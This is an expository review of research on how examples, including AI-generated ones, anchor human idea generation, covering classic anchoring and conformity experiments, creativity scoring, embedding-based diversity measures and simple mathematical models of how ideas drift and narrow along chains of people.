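# How earlier ideas shape new ones: anchoring and social influence in human idea generation, and what changes when the examples come from AI

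## Background: examples, social influence and how similarity is measured

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 800 people and five everyday objects. For a tyre, for example, each volunteer read six suggested uses, ranked them from most to least creative, and then typed one creative use of their own. The instructions defined a creative idea as one that people would find clever, unusual, funny or simply different. The new answer replaced the oldest of the six, and the next volunteer read the updated list. In some versions, ideas from ChatGPT replaced part of the list.

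If most of the six answers turn the tyre into something for the garden, the volunteer's next answer is more likely to involve a garden than if they had seen no examples. Psychologists have studied this tendency in idea generation since at least the early 1990s. It matters more in a chain, where each person sees the ideas of those before them, because the resemblance can build up until a group that began with many different ideas keeps returning to a few. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. AI systems add a new source of examples, because many people now read ideas from a handful of similar models without having asked for them. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure.

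Idea generation means producing new answers to an open question, such as uses for an object, product concepts or plots for a story. The standard laboratory test is the alternate uses task, which goes back to the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. People have a few minutes to name as many unusual uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick, a fork or a tyre. According to *“Robust” but Tiny* (Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly, 2026), it is by far the most widely used test of divergent thinking, the ability to find many different solutions to one problem.

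The classic scoring rates each person on four measures: fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of different categories), elaboration (the amount of detail) and originality (how rare or surprising the uses are). In *The Effect of Dopaminergic Replacement Therapy on Creative Thinking and Insight Problem-Solving*, a study of Parkinson's patients, "a doorstop" earns 0 for elaboration, while a doorstop that keeps a door from slamming in a strong wind earns 2. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for only one use per object, so fluency and flexibility don't apply and originality is the main measure. The task is inexpensive, quick and easy to compare across studies. But it is a low-stakes exercise with everyday objects such as bricks, and its results need support from elsewhere before anyone applies them to novels or research programmes.

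### Anchoring, conformity and fixation

A new idea can resemble an example for several reasons, and writers on the subject often put all of them under the word "anchoring".

Anchoring in the original sense is the pull of a starting value on a numerical judgement. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked about quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen the number 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the given value, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. They found the same effect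 when people worked out the starting value themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, written either in that order or from 1 upwards. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

The term "anchoring" is applied to ideas by analogy with a finding about numbers. The observable effect carries over, because people's answers land closer to something they saw beforehand than they otherwise would. Whether insufficient adjustment explains the effect is a separate question. Ideas do not lie on a scale, so a swing can't be placed halfway between a planter and a sandal sole. It is therefore unclear what a volunteer who started from the planter would be adjusting along.

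Conformity is moving towards other people's answers because other people gave them. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for it in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations or one's own. Informational influence is accepting another person's report as evidence about reality.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which students in a group took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students were secretly following the experimenter's instructions, and on 12 of 18 trials they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. People matching the lines alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. With the majority against them, the 123 real subjects chose its wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, though about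 a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had almost no effect, and three had about as much effect as fifteen. When one other person answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

Deutsch and Gerard reran the task with students either face to face or behind partitions. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors over two series of judgements. Those who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons still made 5.92, although some of them had not understood that their answers were anonymous. When students behind partitions competed as a team for theatre tickets, they made 12.47 errors, and several spoke of an obligation to the others. Students who wrote down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's made only 1.67 errors face to face and 1.37 behind partitions. Much of the influence evidently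 remained when students could not see one another. The partition condition without competition is the closest to the tyre experiment, where people read strangers' answers on a screen.

Fixation occurs when something recently seen or remembered limits a person to a narrow set of solutions, and it can happen without other people's influence. In the water-jar experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, participants solved five practice problems by the same method, filling jar B and then pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. They then had to measure out 18 units with jars A, B and C holding 15, 39 and 3 units. Most used the practised method (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), although adding 15 and 3 is quicker. Nearly everyone who had not done the practice problems simply added 15 and 3. In idea generation, Barbot and colleagues call responses "fixating" when they come from the most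 accessible knowledge or example, even if it suits the task badly. Fixation therefore consists partly of failing to reach other ideas, and measuring only how closely a person's ideas resemble the example can miss this.

The accounts make different predictions when an example has no human author. A random number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates about Africa, so anchoring predicts that an idea from ChatGPT, or one drawn from a hat, influences people about as much as an idea from a person. Fixation also predicts that the source doesn't matter, and that a person's own first idea should have a similar effect. Normative influence requires somebody whose approval counts, so this part of the effect should disappear when there is no such person. Informational influence depends on how good the reader thinks the source is. An idea drawn from a hat should have none, and the influence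 of an idea from an AI system should depend on how much the reader trusts AI on that kind of question. Disclosure (telling people that an example came from AI) should therefore strengthen or weaken the example's influence depending on what they believe about AI.

Beliefs about machines can influence people in different ways. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) review a study of musicians who thought they were improvising with an AI when a hidden person was playing. The musicians felt released from social judgement and took more risks. The same review cites evidence that merely believing an associate is an AI can increase conformity. An experiment that compares seeing six human answers with seeing none cannot separate these influences, because the six answers deliver every kind of influence at once. To separate at least some of them, an experimenter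 has to keep the example the same and change its label.

### Scoring a single idea

Individual creativity is how original or good a single idea is. Collective diversity is how much the ideas in a set, usually from many people, differ from one another. A tool can raise individual creativity while lowering collective diversity. Youngblood and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about AI and culture to writers treating the two as one measure.

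Human ratings are still the reference method for measuring individual creativity. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which at least two trained people score each answer from 1 to 5 for how uncommon it is, how far from ordinary thinking and how clever. The two raters in that paper's data, who did not know which answers came from a machine, agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of .93 (1 is perfect agreement). But they scored more than nine in ten answers, human or machine, between 1 and 2, which leaves little room for group averages to differ. An older method counts how often each answer appears in the sample and treats rare answers as original, so a person's score depends on who else took part.

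Automated scoring usually compares meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often many hundreds, that a language model produces from a text. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow from a common origin, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. In an example that Domanti and colleagues repeat, the object is a shovel and the suggested use is throwing tennis balls for a dog. The two arrows are 68 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of .37 and a distance of .63. Under this method, an answer far from its object counts as original.

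For single answers, raw distance follows human judgement only loosely. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of .20, compared with up to .81 for OCSAI, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 27,217 answers with human ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a scorer from the same line of work. But OCSAI's high correlations come from answers that people wrote. When Domanti and colleagues mixed answers from 81 students with answers from ChatGPT-4o, OCSAI's correlation with the human raters was .28 for the mixed set and .59 for the students' answers alone.

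Automated scorers rate AI ideas higher partly because they are wordier. Human raters had ranked the more creative half of the students above ChatGPT-4o, but OCSAI, a second trained scorer called CLAUS, and ChatGPT-4o itself all rated ChatGPT-4o's answers above those of both halves. Domanti and colleagues then cut every answer to its core idea. (In an earlier study's example, a shoe full of sand with pebbles and a toothpick rake, plus a line about instant relaxation, becomes "portable Zen garden".) ChatGPT-4o's average rating of its own ideas fell from 3.49 to 2.06, and every scorer now rated the more creative students higher, though OCSAI did so only marginally. The earlier study had trimmed answers in the same way, but OCSAI still preferred the AI's. How much of the AI's advantage comes from wordiness is still unsettled.

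### Measuring resemblance and spread

The most direct way to detect the influence of examples is to give them all the same few features, as in the classic experiments with invented toys and creatures, and then count how often those features appear in the ideas of people who saw the examples and people who did not. The difference is called the conformity effect, a slightly misleading name because the count includes resemblance from any cause, social or otherwise. The comparison group is necessary because many people will give an imaginary creature antennae without any prompting. The count covers only the features that the researchers chose, so it can miss other ways in which ideas grow alike.

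Counting the distinct ideas in a pool comes closer to what a company collecting suggestions wants to know, but someone has to decide when two ideas are the same. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, made this decision explicit for fitness products by having a language model sort each idea by context, psychological need and product form. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, is classified as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The scheme allows 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 combinations, and a pool's diversity is the number of combinations it covers. This number depends on how fine the categories are, because a coarser scheme would merge ideas that a finer one keeps apart. It also rises with the size of the pool, so Deng and colleagues compared random groups of equal size, ten people with ten ideas each.

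Embeddings avoid the categories. The usual measure averages the cosine distance over all pairs in a set. For N ideas with embeddings z₁ to z_N, as in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) and many other papers, it is:

D = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Other measures of how varied a set of ideas is use the median similarity between pairs instead of the mean, or the distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour. The Vendi score combines the similarities between all pairs into roughly an effective number of different ideas. To measure how much a person borrowed from a list of AI examples, Ashkinaze and colleagues used the highest similarity between the person's idea and any one example, reasoning that someone who borrows from a list probably borrows a single item.

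In an invented case, two people work without examples and give two ideas each, and every pair among the four ideas is 0.8 apart. Two other people first read the same suggestions. One then offers a planter and a swing, the other a flower bed and a hanging seat. The planter and the flower bed are only 0.1 apart, as are the swing and the hanging seat. The other four pairs, including each person's own two ideas, are still 0.8 apart. The mean distance over the six pairs is (4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) / 6, or about 0.57, compared with 0.8 for the people without examples.

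| Measure | Two unaided people | Two aided people |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between one person's two ideas | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean distance over all six pairs | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Median distance over all six pairs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean distance to the nearest other idea | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Vendi score | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 2 |

Each aided person's ideas look exactly as varied as an unaided person's, but the pool contains half as many different ideas. The median does not change, because four of the six pairs are still at 0.8. This limitation also applies to the main measure used by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which is a median, although their results pointed in the same direction when they used the mean and distances from the centre of the set.

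The same pattern appears in real experiments. Youngblood and colleagues describe one in which each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool that used no AI, but the ideas of the group as a whole were less diverse. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. From one idea to the next, people and sessions both added 1.02 new categories. But the people together covered 208 combinations, while the sessions together covered 89.

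### Where the choice of measure changes the result

Diversity can mean variety within one person's ideas, within one chain or across a whole population, and the last two are easy to confuse in a chain experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran seven chains of twenty answers for each object and condition. If every chain settled on its own theme, with ideas 0.3 apart within a chain and 0.8 apart between chains, the mean distance over all 140 ideas would be about 0.73, because about six in seven pairs join ideas from different chains. That pooled figure would suggest varied ideas, even though the people in any one chain would see only similar ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore separately report the distance of each idea from the examples its author saw, the trend as the chains advance, and the spread of all ideas in a condition.

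Originality is also different from spread, which is measured by comparing the answers with each other. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compares people with language models on the alternate uses task and scores originality as the distance between each answer and the object in the prompt. A thousand copies of one distant answer would score high on originality but have no spread.

Wording is a harder problem, because embeddings respond to it as well as to meaning. In Deng and colleagues' data, two people's differently worded advice to eat plenty of fruit every day had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. Because people vary their wording more than a model does, embeddings exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are. The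 standardised gap between people and the model was two to three times as large with an embedding measure as with Deng and colleagues' categories, although the order of the conditions stayed the same. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports the same weakness for solutions to mathematics problems. Cosine distance, with any of four embedding models, did not reliably separate solutions that took a different approach from solutions that were only worded differently.

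Varied wording can also hide a narrow set of ideas. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, argue that plain distances between answers ignore how the answers cluster. Uses for a brick cluster around building things and weighing things down. An answer widens the space if it falls outside those clusters (crush the brick for dye) or between them ("extreme Jenga" with bricks), and their measure scores each answer on both. Among people's answers to the alternate uses task, those that widened the space more also tended to get higher originality ratings from CLAUS (standardised slope .45). Among AI answers the slope was slightly negative (−.11), so high ratings for single AI answers are a very poor guide to the variety of the pool.

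Counting words is more transparent than using embeddings, but the common statistic depends on sample size. It is the share of distinct word sequences among all the sequences in a pool, and it shrinks as the pool grows because later texts repeat earlier phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) had 50 machine answers per prompt and about three human ones, so it compared texts pair by pair to avoid the large effect that sample size alone would have produced. Word counts can also disagree with embeddings. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three embedding measures put the experimental conditions in nearly the same order, but the count of distinct three-word sequences did not necessarily follow it. Since no measure is plainly the right one, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats text diversity as something that can be observed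 only indirectly, and it fixed a set of embedding and word-based measures before the analysis so that no one could pick the most favorable one afterwards.

Text length may be the most misleading factor, because the embeddings of longer texts move towards a common direction whatever the texts are about. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to judge sentence similarity, the mean similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model built for that purpose, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Only with a third model, mpnet, did it stay nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151.

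The finding overturned an earlier study by Liu, which had concluded that conservative Reddit users, but not liberal ones, began to write more alike after late 2022. Conservative users' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, when the decline stopped. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, a placebo that keeps the length but not the content. The placebo reproduced 81 per cent of the supposed difference between the two groups. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, they found an apparent jump in similarity after the release of ChatGPT, but the placebo reproduced all of it because answers had grown longer. Changes in length are most likely to distort studies that follow a platform over time. Laboratory experimenters can control length in advance, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did by telling ChatGPT to match the length of human answers.

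Liu and Shu also rechecked the best-known experiment on AI help with short stories, in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers with an AI idea produced more similar stories. The result held with all three embedding models, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations compared with the published 0.56, although the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 per cent longer. A common correction distorted the result more than the difference in length did. It subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the results to equal magnitude, which reversed the sign of the effect under every model, to between −0.23 and −0.39. Liu and Shu advise measuring how far each text lies from the centre of its own group, comparing only texts of similar length, and reporting the length placebo next to the main result.

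## Theory: why new ideas resemble examples, and what repeated exposure does

None of these measures explains why an idea resembles an example. Psychologists have offered at least five explanations, and each implies a different way to weaken the effect.

### Explanations for a single exposure

Steven Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, explains the effect through memory. He compares memory to a bag from which a person draws items and puts them back. Each draw makes that item easier to draw again and the others harder, so after a few draws the same handful keeps coming out. Reading an example has much the same effect as drawing it. In one version of this, called part-set cuing, people who have learned a list of words and are given some of them at the start of a test recall fewer of the rest. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave a similar explanation of numerical anchoring,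 called selective accessibility. Asking whether the true figure is above or below 65 per cent brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, and those facts then shape the estimate.

If blocked memories cause the resemblance, a pause or a change of setting should reduce it, and a warning should do little. In one experiment that Smith describes, people who had seen the word ANALOGY had great trouble completing the fragment A?L??GY (the answer is ALLERGY), and a warning to put the earlier word out of their minds did not help. In another, misleading hints for picture puzzles interfered less as more time passed between attempts. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, doubt that heightened memory for the example fully explains the resemblance. Experimenters choose their examples somewhat arbitrarily, and it's not obvious why such an example should come to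 mind more easily than the ordinary ideas a person already has.

People can also reuse an idea because they lose track of where it came from. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which small groups suggested ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each member had to give four ideas per topic that nobody had offered before. About 20 per cent of these ideas were repeats. Yet when the same people sorted a list of ideas by who had suggested them, they made the corresponding mistake at most a few per cent of the time. They knew where the ideas came from but did not check while generating new ones. Anything that makes people check should therefore reduce copying.

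Studies disagree on whether people conform less to examples when they can check their ideas against them. Perttula and Liikkanen cite a 2002 study in which people conformed less under conditions that encouraged them to keep track of sources, such as leaving the examples in view. Marsh and colleagues found no such benefit. Their participants learned invented words that followed hidden rules (all the words for fruit, say, had one syllable and three letters and ended in D), then made up more words after being told not to copy any aspect of the examples. Those who could still see the examples were better at stating the rules but followed them just as often as those who couldn't.

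The last of Marsh and colleagues' four experiments fits the memory explanation well. Participants invented names for painkillers, chemical elements and pastas. Without examples, 17 per cent of the names had an ending typical of the category, such as "-ium" for an element. The figure rose to 33 per cent after participants read real names. It fell to 11 per cent after they read names with arbitrary or mismatched endings, so the examples displaced some of the endings that people would otherwise have used. The arbitrary endings appeared in 8 per cent of the names from people who had seen them, compared with less than 1 per cent from people who had seen no examples. About four minutes later, that 8 per cent had dropped to 3.5 per cent, although use of the mismatched endings had hardly declined.

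Another possibility is that participants take the example as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Someone who reads six short, practical uses for a tyre may conclude that the task calls for short, practical uses. If so, a clear instruction to avoid the examples should end the copying, but such instructions only reduce it. Participants in the invented-word experiments received the instruction before every category and still conformed. In an earlier study by Marsh and two colleagues, participants copied less under strict instructions than under lenient ones, but still copied a substantial amount. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) also found that people responded to instructions but were still influenced by the examples.

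Following an example can also be a reasonable inference, which Deutsch and Gerard described as informational influence. People can learn what others find clever from someone else's use for a tyre, or what works from someone else's machine. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that a designer may invent a new way to store water and knowingly keep the pump from an example, since a complete device needs some way to move the water. If inference drives the effect, people who know little should rely on examples most, and people should ignore examples that are plainly bad. In the design studies that Perttula and Liikkanen review, however, designers reproduced faulty features, and one series of experiments found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. The second result is easier to explain by memory, since an example can only help people recall what they already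 know.

### The sampling account and its test

Perttula and Liikkanen propose that examples may limit new ideas without attracting people to the solutions they contain. Most people begin with the obvious solutions and only then search further afield. If the examples contain those obvious solutions, people who have seen them have fewer easy ideas left to add. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect. It implies that people who have seen examples should come up with fewer new kinds of idea but use the examples' solutions no more often than other people do, whereas conformity implies that they should use those solutions more often.

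To test this, Perttula and Liikkanen asked sixteen mechanical engineering students in Helsinki to think aloud for 20 minutes while sketching as many automatic watering devices for house plants as they could. Each device had to deliver about a decilitre of water a week for at least a month. Half the students first saw four varied designs: punctured water bags on a stand, a bag of ice that thaws on schedule, a pot that releases vapour through pipes, and an electric pump with a timer. They could use these designs but not copy them exactly. The researchers then split every sketch into its water source, its way of regulating the flow, its way of moving the water and its energy source, and counted the different solutions.

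The two groups produced about as many ideas (9.38 on average with examples, 8.75 without) and covered almost the same number of solution categories (12.88 and 13.00). Students who had seen the examples did not use any of the examples' categories significantly more often. The groups differed significantly only in the number of categories that were absent from the examples, which was 6.00 for the students who had seen them and 13.00 for the others. Perttula and Liikkanen concluded that the examples had used up solutions and that the students had not conformed.

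But the two figures are counted differently. For the students who had seen examples, the count leaves out every category that the examples contained, which removes about seven. For the others it leaves out nothing, so their 13.00 is the same as their total. These students also drew pumps, timers and separate tanks, at similar rates, and applying the same deduction to them would probably remove most of the gap. The comparison would then show only that a pump adds a category to a list that doesn't already include one. With eight students in each group, the study could also have missed a real rise in copying. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest several reasons why they found no such rise, including the variety of their four examples, the long session and the instruction not to replicate.

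The sampling account also implies that an example nobody would have thought of should do no harm, because it doesn't use up an obvious answer. But the arbitrary word endings in the experiments by Marsh and colleagues are such examples, and people both adopted them and dropped the usual endings. So the sampling account cannot replace the other explanations, though it may describe part of what happens when the examples are commonplace. The kind of example also mattered in *The impact of examples on creative design*, where people who saw "restrictive" examples, which stay within the usual solutions, proposed less original solutions than people who saw "expansive" ones, which lead beyond them.

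### What averaging does along a chain

For a chain of people, the simplest assumption is that every new idea is part example and part the person's own. Suppose that a single number describes each idea, such as how strongly a use for a tyre relates to gardening, and that people without examples average 0. Each person sees the previous person's output x, would have produced y alone, and gives a weighted average of the two:

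next output = w × x + (1 − w) × y

The weight w measures how strongly the example influences people's ideas, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they repeat it). The sampling account corresponds to w = 0.

After t links, a fraction wᵗ of the seed remains. With w = 0.5, a seed at 10 leads to an average of 5 at the first link, 2.5 at the second and about 0.3 at the fifth, or about 3 per cent of the seed. The seed's influence also fades towards zero with w = 0.8, but more slowly. A third of it remains after five links, and it takes about sixteen links to fall to 3 per cent.

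The variety of the ideas follows a different course. Call the variance of people's own ideas τ². A person's own idea contributes (1 − w)²τ² to the variance of the output, and the inherited part contributes w² times the variance one link earlier. The total stops changing when it equals

τ² × (1 − w) / (1 + w)

which is one third of τ² at w = 0.5 and one ninth at w = 0.8. Most of the narrowing happens early. Take many parallel chains whose seeds are as varied as unaided ideas, with w = 0.5. Their variance falls from τ² to 0.50τ² at the first link, 0.38τ² at the second and 0.34τ² at the third, then barely moves. If every chain starts from the same seed, the variance across chains is 0.25τ² at the first link and rises to 0.33τ². An experimenter who used one seed for all chains would therefore see their ideas grow slightly more varied with time.

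Ideas within a chain are more alike than ideas from different chains, because neighbouring ideas share part of their content. At w = 0.5, the average squared difference between two consecutive ideas is one sixth of that between the ideas of two unaided people. At w = 0.8, it is about one forty-fifth.

Variety survives in this model because each person brings a fresh idea. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a similar model from research on opinions, follows the same people over many rounds. As described in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), each person repeatedly averages the others' current opinions but keeps some weight, called stubbornness, on the opinion they started with. If everyone is somewhat stubborn and influence can travel from anyone to anyone, opinions settle at different points, each a weighted average of all the starting opinions. Without stubbornness, this becomes the older DeGroot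 model, in which people who listen only to one another normally end up agreeing.

Averaging always narrows the range of ideas, but people may not combine ideas that way. Suppose instead that each person repeats the example with probability w and otherwise gives their own idea. The seed fades at the same rate on average, but the long-run variance across chains is the full τ², because each idea passed along is one that somebody came up with, not a blend. Each chain repeats one idea for a while and then jumps to another. A person who reads "planter" and writes "planter" is closer to this model than to averaging.

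### Chains of Bayesian learners

A better-known theory of chains, called iterated learning, comes from research on how languages change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a series of learners, each of whom hears sentences from the previous learner, infers a language from them and produces sentences for the next. Every learner starts with a prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing any sentences. Following Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that a speaker of that language would produce the sentences just heard. The learner then picks a language at random in proportion to the results, which is called sampling from the posterior.

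Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over generations, the probability of a learner speaking a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. Suppose one generation already speaks languages in the proportions of the prior. Its sentences then occur exactly as often as the next learners expect, and if those learners sample a language from their updated beliefs, they again choose languages in the proportions of the prior. The influence of the first learner's language fades because later learners are exposed to it only indirectly, through earlier learners, while each of them applies the prior afresh.

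Their illustration has two languages. The prior probability of the first is 0.6, the languages agree on half of the objects people might talk about, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the fifth learner after the first person in the chain speaks the first language is 0.604 if the first person speaks it, and 0.594 if the first person speaks the other language.

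If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the same numbers lead to about 95 per cent of them using the first language. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 in its favour gives the same result, so a slight shared preference can lead to near-uniformity. This matters for idea generation because people are usually asked for one creative idea, and someone who picks their best candidate may behave more like these learners than like those who sample.

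The convergence proof assumes that all learners share one prior and one way of learning, know how speakers produce sentences, and each hear only one predecessor. It also assumes that the chain can get from any language to any other. Otherwise, it can get stuck, and the seed can have a permanent effect. Learners do not need to be strictly Bayesian, however. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradual numerical adjustment, because they also learn and reproduce imperfectly.

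Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including memory limits and knowledge from other fields. In idea generation, a chain can therefore drift towards garden uses for tyres because everybody thinks of gardens easily. Parallel chains would then end in the same place whatever their starting examples, and an observer could mistake shared habits of thought for the influence of examples.

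Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, connect this theory to the averaging model. They consider people who see a quantity such as the width of a fish and reproduce it from memory for the next person. If the prior and the noise in perception both follow a normal distribution, the best guess is a weighted average of what the person saw and the average of the prior. The weight on what they saw is

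w = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

People give little weight to a vague impression or to anything that conflicts with firm expectations. As in the averaging model, the seed's influence shrinks by a factor of w at each link, and results from laboratory chains have supported the predicted drift towards the prior. But how much variety remains depends on what people do with the posterior. Xu and Griffiths distinguish between people who sample from it and people who take its average, and within each group, between those who reproduce with noise and those who reproduce perfectly.

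In their simulations, the noise has half the standard deviation of the prior, so w = 0.8. The table shows the long-run variance under their formulas and under the averaging and copying models at the same w. The variance of the prior, or of people's own ideas, is 1.

| What each person does | Long-run variance |
|---|---|
| Samples and reproduces with noise | 1.25 |
| Repeats the example or gives an own idea | 1.00 |
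| Takes the best guess and reproduces with noise | 0.69 |
| Samples and reproduces perfectly | 0.56 |
| Averages the example with an own idea | 0.11 |
| Takes the best guess and reproduces perfectly | 0 |

On average, the seed's influence fades equally fast in all six cases, so measuring only that speed cannot distinguish them. They still differ in how much variety remains, from none to more than people started with. Sampling with noisy reproduction keeps the whole spread of the prior and adds the noise to it. If people instead take the best guess and reproduce it perfectly, they add nothing new, so every chain converges to the average of the prior.

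### When part of the examples come from outside

So far all examples have come from inside the chain. Now suppose that a share p of them come from an outside source, such as an AI system, whose ideas have an average of m. The source does not change, and the other examples still come from the previous person. People's own ideas have an average of 0. The first exposure moves the average output to w × p × m. Later people receive the source's influence twice, directly and through earlier people whom it has already moved. The average settles at

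wpm / (1 − w(1 − p))

With w = p = 0.5 and m = 1, the first exposure moves the average by 0.25, and the chain settles at 0.33. Raising w to 0.8 increases these values to 0.40 and 0.67.

A one-shot experiment can understate the effect of a shared source, because the long-run shift is 1 / (1 − w(1 − p)) times the first one. This multiple is largest when the source is rare (small p) and people follow examples closely (large w). As an illustration, at w = 0.8 and p = 0.1, a first shift of 0.08 grows to 0.29. If every example comes from the source, the shift does not grow, because nobody sees anyone else's idea.

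| Pull of examples (w) | Share from the source (p) | First shift | Long-run shift | Remaining difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

The last column concerns two groups whose own ideas have different averages. In this model, a shared source pulls both groups towards m and so makes them more alike, but it may reduce variety within each group only slightly further. At w = p = 0.5, a source that always gives the same idea, one standard deviation from the average of people's own ideas, lowers the long-run variance only from 0.33 to 0.32. The drop is small because people switch between following the source and following each other, which restores some of the variety.

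At w = 1, where people only copy, the formula gives m for any p above zero, so the size of the source affects how fast the average changes but not where it ends up. At p = 0.01, the average takes about 69 links to get halfway to m. *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits* (2025) reaches the same endpoint with a more detailed model of speakers who copy each other. When some speakers never change and those speakers all favour the same trait, everyone else eventually adopts it, whatever the starting mixture.

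*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents the closest published model of a fixed AI source, though it covers writing style and explicitly excludes content. Each writer has a preferred style, repeatedly takes suggestions from the same unchanging LLM, and settles at (1 − λ) times the preferred style plus λ times the LLM's, where λ is the pressure to conform. The chain formula has the same form, with λ equal to 0.33 in the first row of the table and 0.67 in the second. If writers have no preferred style to return to and all adapt to the same target, their differences disappear.

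Thejaswi and colleagues also consider a model that is retrained on what writers produce. When all writers conform equally, the model ends up at a weighted average of their preferred styles, so its original bias disappears. But the writers' styles still end up as close together as they would with an unchanging model. Personalized models, trained partly on each writer's own work, can keep those styles further apart.

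*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the DeGroot model an AI system that learns from the population's beliefs and reports a summary back. People receive private information only once, at the beginning, so they always end up agreeing, and the paper examines how far their shared belief is from what all the information together would support. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across a broad range of social networks, because the system keeps learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Systems trained on particular groups or topics do reliably improve on having no AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) finds a sharper threshold in a model where N agents share beliefs through an AI, with trust λ₁ in one direction and λ₂ in the other. The threshold is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. Simulated groups approached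 the truth when this product was 0.9, but all fifteen settled on a false value when it was 1.1. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold.

These results depend on there being a true value to measure beliefs against, which a task like thinking of uses for a tyre doesn't have. The feedback from people to the source and back still applies to open-ended ideas, as does the finding that a group without fresh input ends in agreement.

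### Where open-ended ideas break the assumptions

In the averaging formulas, ideas are points on a scale. If people copy whole ideas instead, the long-run variance at w = 0.8 is 1 rather than 0.11.

The weight w probably also varies with the person, the instructions and the time since exposure, and the design studies suggest that familiar examples pull ideas toward them more strongly than strange ones do. It can even be negative, as when some of the Helsinki students used the examples to decide which ideas to avoid. At w = −0.2 the averaging formula gives a variance of 1.5τ², so a chain of people who avoid what they have just read would produce more varied ideas than people working alone.

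The model also assumes that a person's own idea is the one they would have had without the example. If examples block other memories, the range of the person's own ideas narrows too, and the model underestimates the loss of variety. But examples can also suggest ideas. The Helsinki students mentioned an example just before 13 of the 47 additional solutions that their group produced. In those cases there is no separate "own idea" for the weight 1 − w to apply to.

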